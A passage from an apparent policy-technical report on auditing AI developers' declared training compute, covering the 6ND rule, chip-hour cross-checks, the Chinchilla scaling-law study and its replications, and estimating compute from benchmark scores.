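For some large dense models (those without experts), the Commission accepts the 6ND rule with the total number of parameters. For other models, providers have to multiply the number of passes by the number of operations in each. A footnote defines a model as large if it has significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Read literally, this would make almost every model large, since a twelfth of 8,192 tokens is 683. The intended measure is probably the model's width, which is H × d in the earlier formula. The 8-billion-parameter example has a width of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens, and attention adds 29% to the arithmetic done with its weights.

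A hardware count can be far off, as one of the Commission's examples shows. "Model H" has one billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours to train. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs. Under the 6ND rule, that would mean about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. Either the chips ran at far below 50% utilization, or many of the hours went into something other than ordinary training passes.

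The guidelines also set out what a provider has to include when checking the threshold:

| Activity | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's weights, including fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded data | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
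| Training a larger model in order to distil it into this one | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed data experiments whose results are discarded | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The rule on synthetic data can add a lot to the total. Generating text takes only forward passes, at 2N FLOPs per token. If a developer generates ten answers of similar length for every one it keeps, each training token takes 20N FLOPs to generate and 6N to train on. The total of 26N is more than four times what the basic rule gives.

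Reinforcement learning also involves generating large amounts of text. Reflection trained Beam this way for four weeks on about 10,500 GB300 chips. If all the chips ran throughout, and the GB300 has the same 16-bit peak speed as the GB200, they could have done about 6 × 10^25 FLOPs. At 5% utilization, they would have done roughly as much computing as the model's initial training required. Besides the size of the initial dataset (23.8 trillion tokens), an auditor would need to know how many tokens the model generated and trained on during reinforcement learning.

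### A worked example: Apertus 70B

Apertus is a family of open models trained on a Swiss public supercomputer. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives enough detail to do both counts for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's GH200. The GH200's GPU has the same design and 16-bit peak speed as the H100, 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second.

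The 6ND rule gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.30 × 10^24 FLOPs

The developers counted the operations in each part of the model and got 6.74 × 10^24. Most of the 7% difference comes from attention over a context of 4,096 tokens. At peak speed, the chips could have done

6,000,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) = 2.14 × 10^25 FLOPs

The implied utilization is 6.74 ÷ 21.4, or about 32%. This is below the figures for Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 but well above those for EngGPT2 and Beam, so the declaration is plausible. The reported speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs also fits, since it implies 33% utilization and 5.8 million GPU-hours for the whole dataset.

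The 6 million hours leave out failures, downtime, loading the weights and early performance problems. With these included, the developers estimate that training would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which lowers the utilization to 21%. Both figures are reasonable, but an auditor has to know which hours a declaration includes before comparing it with a log.

Suppose the developers had declared only half the tokens, 7.5 trillion, for the same 6 million GPU-hours. The declared compute would fall to 3.37 × 10^24 FLOPs and the implied utilization to 16%. That is low for the main training phase of a dense model, so an auditor should ask for an explanation. Low utilization would not prove the declaration false, since the OPEN-1B run got only about 5% from its H100s while using fully reproducible software.

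The same lie would be harder to notice at a more efficient developer. If the true utilization were 56%, declaring half the tokens would make it look like 28%, which is unremarkable. A developer could also halve the declared GPU-hours along with the tokens, leaving the implied utilization unchanged. The check is therefore useful only if the hours come from records the developer could not have altered.

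The hours alone don't show that the run stayed below the EU threshold either. Six million GPU-hours would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOPs at 47% utilization, which is high but achievable. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence of how fast these chips ran on this model.

### Using a replay to predict the chip logs

Replaying a few steps can provide that evidence. The verifier counts the operations in one step and multiplies by the declared number of steps. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which estimates what academic groups can afford to train, uses the same extrapolation. It warns that automatic counting tools are approximate and that some count only matrix multiplications. Dividing the FLOPs by peak speed would underestimate training time, so the study also measures real speeds.

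If the verifier also times the step, it can predict the chip-hours without assuming any utilization. *Pythia* (2023) reports the training time of its models with this formula:

chip-hours = seconds per step × number of steps × number of chips ÷ 3,600

Suppose a replay of Apertus confirms the speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, training on the falsely declared 7.5 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million GPU-hours. If the logs show 6 million, more than half the GPU-hours are unexplained, and the developer can no longer attribute the excess to slow software.

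Comparing the logged chip-hours with what the declared steps should have needed can reveal some frauds that sampled replay would probably miss, such as months of training hidden behind a single false join between checkpoints. If the chip logs are complete, they will include the hours spent on the hidden training, which the declared steps can't account for.

A verifier has to time training steps under the original conditions. Chips usually work less efficiently in large clusters because they spend more time exchanging data. In tests with a fixed batch size, GPUs training Apertus 70B were about 80% as efficient in a group of 4,096 as in a group of 32, the smallest tested. A verifier that timed the small group would expect the full run to take about 4.6 million GPU-hours, but an accurate log would show at least 5.8 million. The verifier also needs to use the original software, since the reproducible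 version may be several times slower. It should time steps from every phase because utilization can change between phases. EngGPT2's fell from 21% in initial training to 8% in mid-training.

A dishonest developer might slow its software down on purpose. If the declared program wasted half its time, the replay would predict twice as many chip-hours as necessary, and the developer could use the difference for other work. The verifier therefore also has to estimate the best utilization that good software could achieve for that training job on that cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

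### What a gap may mean

Even in an honest run, the predicted and logged GPU-hours differ. Olmo 3 32B trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its initial phase, at a reported 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, which should take 780,000 GPU-hours. The phase actually ran for about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or 977,000 GPU-hours, including time lost to crashes and other engineering problems. The predicted time is a fifth lower than the logged time.

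The missing 197,000 GPU-hours could also have been used to train a second model. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, another model of its size could have been trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in the missing time. Nothing suggests that the developers did this, but an auditor could not rule it out from the totals alone.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong during the Apertus runs. A fault in the Linux operating system crashed machines, a driver bug slowed processors unpredictably, and other users' jobs held up the shared storage. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale, so a crash destroyed 12 minutes of work on average. If a crash happened every four hours, the lost work alone would take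 up 5% of the time.

An auditor can check such explanations. Crashes leave error messages and restarts in the logs, and repeated steps should reproduce the earlier results. Abandoned training is another legitimate reason for a gap. The Apertus team switched its 8-billion-parameter model to 8-bit arithmetic for 300 billion tokens, then went back to an earlier checkpoint because the loss had risen. The abandoned training used compute but did not contribute to the final weights.

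Experiments can use far more compute than failures do. Training one model of each size in the Pythia suite took 136,070 GPU-hours, but the project used 544,280 because the researchers trained every model on two versions of the data and then had to repeat all the training. Olmo 3's developers tested four learning rates for fine-tuning in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours.

The gap is even larger for the successor to Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists logged training segments totalling about 2 million GPU-hours, while the project received an allocation of 9 million. The logged figure leaves out some training phases, fine-tuning, evaluation, experiments and idle time. The difference of 7 million GPU-hours is more than the original 70-billion-parameter model used in its main run. If a commercial developer had a similar gap, an auditor would have to examine the other jobs individually,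 because a fixed allowance for overheads large enough to cover the gap would also be large enough to cover an entire undeclared run.

### Why matching totals do not identify the model

Even an exact match between the declared FLOPs and the chip logs would not show which model the developer trained, because 6ND depends only on the product of N and D. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, and so does training one with 35 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The total would also be the same for two separate models with 35 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, or for a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 70 billion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

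The content of the data doesn't affect the total either. A token from a chemical weapons manual takes as much arithmetic as one from a cookery book. A developer could therefore train a forbidden model but declare a permitted one of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, and every figure in the check would be correct.

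## What the Chinchilla study found and how its figures held up

The same amount of training compute can train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more data, but the resulting models are not equally good. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked which model size N and number of training tokens D give the lowest loss for a fixed training compute C. A model trained with that combination is compute-optimal.

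At the time, developers were mostly making their models bigger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, less than two per parameter. This fitted the advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an influential OpenAI study by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They had concluded that developers should train very big models on comparatively little data and stop long before the loss levelled off. Given ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data.

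### More than 400 training runs, analysed in three ways

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They assumed that the best model size and the best amount of data both follow power laws:

N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b

The exponents a and b add up to 1, because compute is proportional to N times D. If both are 0.5, a developer with 100 times the compute should use a model ten times as large and ten times as much data. If a is 0.73, as Kaplan and colleagues estimated, the model should be 29 times as large and the data only 3.5 times as large.

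The most direct of the three methods compares training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues did four training runs at each model size, the longest 16 times the length of the shortest, and recorded how the loss fell as compute grew. They found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, then fitted power laws to the model sizes and token counts of those runs.

Another method uses equal-compute curves, which the team called IsoFLOP profiles. They chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each budget, giving the smaller ones more data. For each budget, plotting final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve. Models on the left are too small to make good use of the data, and those on the right are too large for the data they get. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model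 size for that budget.

The remaining method fits a single formula for the loss to all the final results at once.

| Source of the estimate | a (model size) | b (data) |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal-compute curves | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Repeating the equal-compute analysis on other data gave similar values of a, 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two recommendations by training two models with 10^21 FLOPs each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues would have chosen, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own prediction. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

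### The test against Gopher

The three methods gave a best model size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs. The team chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much data.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4% and did worse on only four of the 62 tasks. It also predicted text better in every part of the Pile, a large public text collection, but Hoffmann and colleagues give this result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which is more likely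 to include some of the test passages.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a newer version of the Adam optimizer and kept a more precise copy of its weights during training, and in smaller experiments these changes lowered the loss by themselves. The two budgets were also only roughly equal. The 6ND rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, while Hoffmann and colleagues' detailed count for Gopher was 6.3 × 10^23. They acknowledge that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale and that they had none at intermediate scales. Still, the result is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, though it doesn't establish the best size.

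### The loss formula and its lowest point

The formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with these published constants:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data. It is above zero because even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss.

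The exponents to four decimal places are 0.3392 and 0.2849, and the extra digits matter. Using these values, Chinchilla's size term is 0.085 and its data term is 0.142, which gives a predicted loss of 1.92. Gopher's terms are 0.053 and 0.221, which give a predicted loss of 1.97. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the predicted loss by less than its smaller amount of training data raises it.

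To find the compute-optimal split, replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

The loss is lowest where a small change in N no longer affects it. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, the gain from a slightly larger model exactly cancels the harm from having slightly less data. Solving for N and D gives

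N_opt = G × (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β).

For Gopher's budget, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. The published constants give G = 1.30 and a = 0.456, so

N_opt = 1.30 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.456 ≈ 40 billion parameters

D_opt = 9.6 × 10^22 ÷ (40 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 trillion tokens

That is about 59 tokens per parameter, three times as many as Chinchilla had.

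### Twenty tokens per parameter

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from two of the study's three methods, the training curves and the equal-compute curves. Hoffmann and colleagues used all three to project how much data larger models would need. The compute column comes from the training curves.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Tokens: training curves | Tokens: equal-compute curves | Tokens: loss formula |
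|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10^20 | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.23 × 10^22 | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10^23 | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10^24 | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10^24 | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10^26 | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

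According to the training curves, the best ratio stays between 20 and 22 tokens per parameter at every size. With D = 20N, the 6ND rule becomes

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C/120)

At the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, this gives a model with 289 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. At California's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, it gives 913 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

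The paper's projections are worth recomputing before use, because some are inconsistent. The main text gives 4.41 × 10^24 FLOPs and 4.2 trillion tokens for a 175-billion-parameter model, but these figures don't match the paper's table. The loss formula's projections for the same model list 1.26 × 10^24 FLOPs and 12.0 trillion tokens, but training on that many tokens would take ten times as much compute.

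The loss formula's estimates differ from those of the other two methods by much more than such slips could explain. For a model with a trillion parameters, its estimate of the data needed is more than four times the one from the training curves. The main cause was a mistake in fitting the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the gap to a slight curve in the results, which the formula's fit followed more closely because it gave the smallest runs less weight.

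### Epoch AI's replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, refitted the formula. They had no access to DeepMind's results, so they recovered the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each dot on the chart represents a run, and its position gives the model size and compute, while its colour gives the loss. They converted the PDF to SVG, a format that stores every dot's coordinates and colour as text, and used the axes and colour scale to turn these into numbers. The scale has only 256 colours, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five that had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

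The table compares the two sets of constants. The last three rows apply them to Gopher's budget.

| | Published | Refitted (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| a | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |
| Best model size | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
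| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |

The refitted formula gives almost exactly Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens as the best combination, so it no longer conflicts with the other two methods. If the five excluded runs are included, the best ratio of tokens to parameters becomes 25.6, which is still consistent with the rule of about 20.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two reasons why the published constants fit badly. One is rounding. The paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file has 0.2849. Since the formula raises numbers like 100 billion to this power, the missing digits inflate the data term by about 13%. The other reason is that the DeepMind team had the fitting program average the errors over all the runs, when it was supposed to add them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best constants. Sebastian Borgeaud,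 one of the study's lead authors, confirmed this after the replication came out.

The same mistake explains the paper's implausibly small error range. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval, from a fit to 240 runs, is about 50 times wider. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the narrower one would require 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, about 600,000 in total. The DeepMind team calculated its interval by refitting the formula to random selections of the runs and measuring how much the answer varied. Each refit also stopped early, near its starting values, so the answers barely varied.

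The corrected error range is wide at larger scales. For runs of 10^26 FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find their fit consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The best ratio is hard to locate because the loss changes little around it. In the refitted formula, halving the best model size and doubling the data at Gopher's compute budget raises the ratio from 18 to 74 tokens per parameter, but raises the loss only from 1.974 to 1.979. An optimal run could have reached that loss with 16% less compute. The extra training compute is small for a model that costs half as much to run, and developers often accept a larger increase. Apertus 70B, for example, trained on about 214 tokens per parameter.

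### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the disagreement came mainly from the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and the loss is best if the rate reaches its minimum just as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens and took the losses of shorter runs from partway through it, before the learning rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that most of the models in the earlier study were much smaller than theirs.

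Two studies from June 2024 tested this explanation and found that the schedule mattered little. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embedding tables out of their parameter counts. These tables are a negligible part of a large model, but they make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Their share shrinks as a small model grows, so the count without them rises faster than the full count. Leaving them out therefore makes the best model size appear to rise faster with compute than it does.

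Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for models as small as those in the earlier study, leaving the embedding tables out of the parameter count. The simulated data gave a = 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the published ones, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found. They also trained five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave a = 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with the embeddings left out.

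In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older set-up with models of up to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. The last column shows the range of the best ratio across the budgets they tested.

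| Set-up | a | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no learning-rate decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because 0.73 already included a correction for batch size. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88 without the correction.

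Leaving out the output layer understates the compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also used a warm-up for every model, raising the learning rate from near zero over the first 3,000 steps of training. This took about 1.6 billion tokens in Porian and colleagues' reproduction. The smallest models should ideally have finished training before the warm-up ended, so getting past it took more data than they needed. Matching the schedule to the length of each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had considered essential, lowered a by only 0.03. In the last set-up, a reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate.

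The two explanations are compatible. In both, the largest factor is the parts of the model that Kaplan and colleagues did not count, and both support the Chinchilla exponent. An auditor could therefore see very different scaling laws from two honest developers if they counted parameters differently or tuned small models badly.

### What later fits left standing

The finding that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion has held up best. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the DeepMind paper's parameter counts don't match its own descriptions of the models. For all 50 models, the standard formula gives a lower count than the paper does, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Most of the published counts fit only if each attention layer has five tables of weights instead of the standard four.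 But refitting the loss formula with each set of counts gave constants that did not differ significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. With the standard counts, the ratio stayed closer to constant as compute grew.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors to see which would change the result. Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor shifts the best ratio but keeps it constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters is more harmful, because it changes the counts of small models by a larger percentage than those of big ones. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters gave values of α from 0.20 to 0.48, so the best ratio rose or fell with compute. Kaplan and colleagues made an error of this kind when they left embeddings out of their parameter counts.

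Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue on theoretical grounds that α and β are both exactly 1/3 for current language models. This makes a exactly 0.5. The recovered Chinchilla data fit their version well once they exclude runs with very little data, and so do the results of a separate family of models called Farseer. They present universal exponents as a hypothesis that still needs testing. If it is right, the best ratio is

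D/N = (B/A)³

and depends on the data and the design of the model through A and B. Because of the cube, a 26% change in B/A is enough to double the ratio.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less general than the exponent. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12 on two newer collections of web text. As in the Chinchilla study, the ratio did not change noticeably with compute. The best ratio also depends on how the software cuts text into tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant. If 20 tokens per parameter is best when the average token covers four bytes, then a developer whose tokens average five bytes should use 16.

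The individual constants are much less reliable than the exponent a. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formula to models trained on Wikipedia and got A = 239 with one choice of training runs and A = 4.26 million with another. The estimates can differ this much because a change in α can largely make up for a change in A over the range of the runs. If N and D also rise together from run to run, it's impossible to tell from the data which of them lowered the loss, so the runs need to cover many ratios of D to N. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) also points out that researchers often don't release the models and code behind their scaling laws, so nobody else can check the fit.

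The equal-compute method, which had seemed the safer choice after the loss formula went wrong, also has a problem. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can give slightly wrong answers even with perfect data. The valleys are not exact parabolas, and unless α and β are equal they are lopsided, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies to one side of the true one. With the published Chinchilla constants, the error in the best number of tokens is at most about 5%. It can grow if the tested model sizes aren't centred on the true optimum, which nobody knows in advance. For Meta's Llama 3 data, the method recommended about 60% more tokens than the loss formula did. Following it for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. Czech and colleagues recommend the loss formula, if it is fitted properly.

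The formula may be too simple. It adds a size term and a data term, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is large or small. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version in which the two terms interact. When fitted to the Farseer models, this version predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the original formula's error. It did only slightly better on the most distant predictions, except when the fit used a sparser selection of runs. In that case, it cut the error from 9.8 to 1.6.

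Even with the right formula and good data, predictions far beyond the tested range remain very uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread comes from fitting programs that stop before reaching the best fit, but in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

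The factors are so large because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, and a 10% error in estimating that loss leads to an error of about 70% in the compute. The largest budget in DeepMind's equal-compute experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and the EU threshold is more than 3,000 times that.

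## What scaling laws can and cannot say about a declaration

A scaling law can predict a model's loss from the model size and number of training tokens in the developer's declaration. If the verifier measures a very different loss on the finished model, something in the declaration may be wrong. Scaling laws can also help estimate a model's training compute from its performance, and governments can use them to decide how large a run has to be before a rule applies. These three uses need very different degrees of precision.

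### Predicting the loss of a declared run

Baker and colleagues list agreement with a scaling law among the regularities a verifier could check, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether this works as an audit. The Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate roughly how sensitive such a check would be. The verifier can count the parameters in the weights file, so the token count is the easiest figure to lie about.

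For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the rounded constants in the Chinchilla paper give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10^9)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If the developer used only half the declared tokens, the last term grows by a factor of 2^0.28, or 1.21, and the loss rises by 0.035, which is less than 2%. The table repeats the calculation with the unrounded constants and with those from the replication by Besiroglu and colleagues. It also covers a developer that used twice the declared tokens, which is the more likely lie under a limit on training compute.

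| Constants | Loss with half the declared tokens | Loss with the declared tokens | Loss with twice the declared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.972 | 1.937 | 1.908 |
| Published, four decimals | 1.952 | 1.921 | 1.895 |
| Refitted | 1.996 | 1.974 | 1.957 |

Under the refitted formula, halving the tokens raises the loss by 0.022 and doubling them lowers it by 0.017. The choice of constants matters more than either change. If the refitted formula is right, an honest run reaches a loss of 1.974, from which a verifier using the published constants to four decimals would conclude that the developer had trained on only a third of the declared tokens, although both sets of constants describe the same experiments. E in the refitted formula has a standard error of 0.03, which is also larger than the effect of halving the tokens, though errors in the constants partly cancel out in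 a prediction.

The loss also depends on the test text and on how the software splits it into tokens. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but the first model's tokens average four bytes and the second's average five. The second model's loss per token is 25% higher because its tokens are longer. A verifier can correct for this by measuring every model's loss per byte on the same text, but then it needs a scaling law for that text.

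### Estimating compute from performance

Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models and sometimes has to estimate the training compute of models whose developers publish almost nothing about it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how it does this from benchmark scores:

1. It collects scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute it knows.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
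3. It finds the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score and reads off the compute.
4. It checks whether the estimates stay reasonable when it leaves out some of the scores, and combines them with anything it knows about the developer's chips.

For leading models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models would have made the estimates too high.

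In early 2025, Epoch AI used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a comparison of Chinese and other developers. It called the results more speculative than most of its estimates and kept them out of the underlying dataset. They were good enough for the comparison because adding them hardly changed the overall trend.

Estimates of training compute can be too imprecise to show whether a run crossed a legal threshold. Epoch AI gives the figures in its database one of three confidence grades, based on how much it had to assume about details the developer did not report. The grades correspond to 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. At the lowest grade, the interval around an estimate of 10^25 FLOPs runs from 3.2 × 10^23, less than Chinchilla used, to 3.1 × 10^26, about three times California's threshold.

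Benchmark scores are an imprecise guide to compute because they change slowly as compute grows. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that, above 10^24 FLOPs, ten times the compute adds about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Doubling the compute therefore adds less than four points. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, ten times the compute adds about 17 points, but the trend is much noisier.

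Differences between training methods can change a model's score much more than doubling its compute does. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, to its training compute, release period and developer. In their fit, doubling compute raises a score of 50% to about 56%. But after they allowed for developer and period, the model at the 90th percentile still used its compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th. At equal compute, that is roughly the difference between scoring 65% and 35%.

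Some of that spread may come from compute the study didn't count, because it used the 6ND rule, which leaves out work such as generating training data. Compute explained only 32% of the variation across all the models, but it mattered more for the best ones. Mertens and colleagues attribute 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best model in their last period, to scale. A developer would therefore struggle to pass off a leading model as a tiny run, but could easily hide a twofold difference in compute.

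The result also depends on how much compute the model may use to answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks and found that letting them generate more tokens raised scores substantially in several fields. A verifier could therefore get different estimates of training compute from the same weights, unless it gives the model and the reference models the same token budget.

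### Choosing the size at which a rule applies

Setting a compute limit doesn't require an accurate prediction for any particular model. Shavit uses the Chinchilla projections to indicate how large future runs might be, up to a model with 10 trillion parameters that needs 1.3 × 10^28 FLOPs. His scheme guarantees a high chance of detection only for runs that use at least twice the compute limit. He argues that smaller violations may matter little, because loss falls at best logarithmically as compute grows. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, doubling Chinchilla's compute and dividing it optimally between parameters and data lowers the loss only from 1.974 to 1.956. Such a slow change makes loss a poor check on compute, but it also restricts what a developer gains by going slightly over the limit.

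A small change in loss can still bring an important new ability, and Shavit concedes that scaling laws cannot yet reliably predict abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the relationship between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

Regulators also have to decide whether the threshold should follow the largest runs or a fixed level of ability. Baker and colleagues define large-scale development as using thousands of high-end chips over several months, so their threshold rises as chips improve. A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model in its dataset to exceed 10^26 FLOPs in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

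A compute threshold meant to cover every model with a certain ability has to fall over time. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the compute that major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro (15% after correcting for guessing) fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments record compute, data and model size together, with separate criteria for each, because each figure is easier to interpret alongside the others.

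### Why a fixed reference goes out of date

The most obvious reference point is the compute-optimal ratio, which is about 20 tokens per parameter according to Epoch AI, but many developers exceed it to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

| Model | Year | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 39 | 39 |
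| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 484 |

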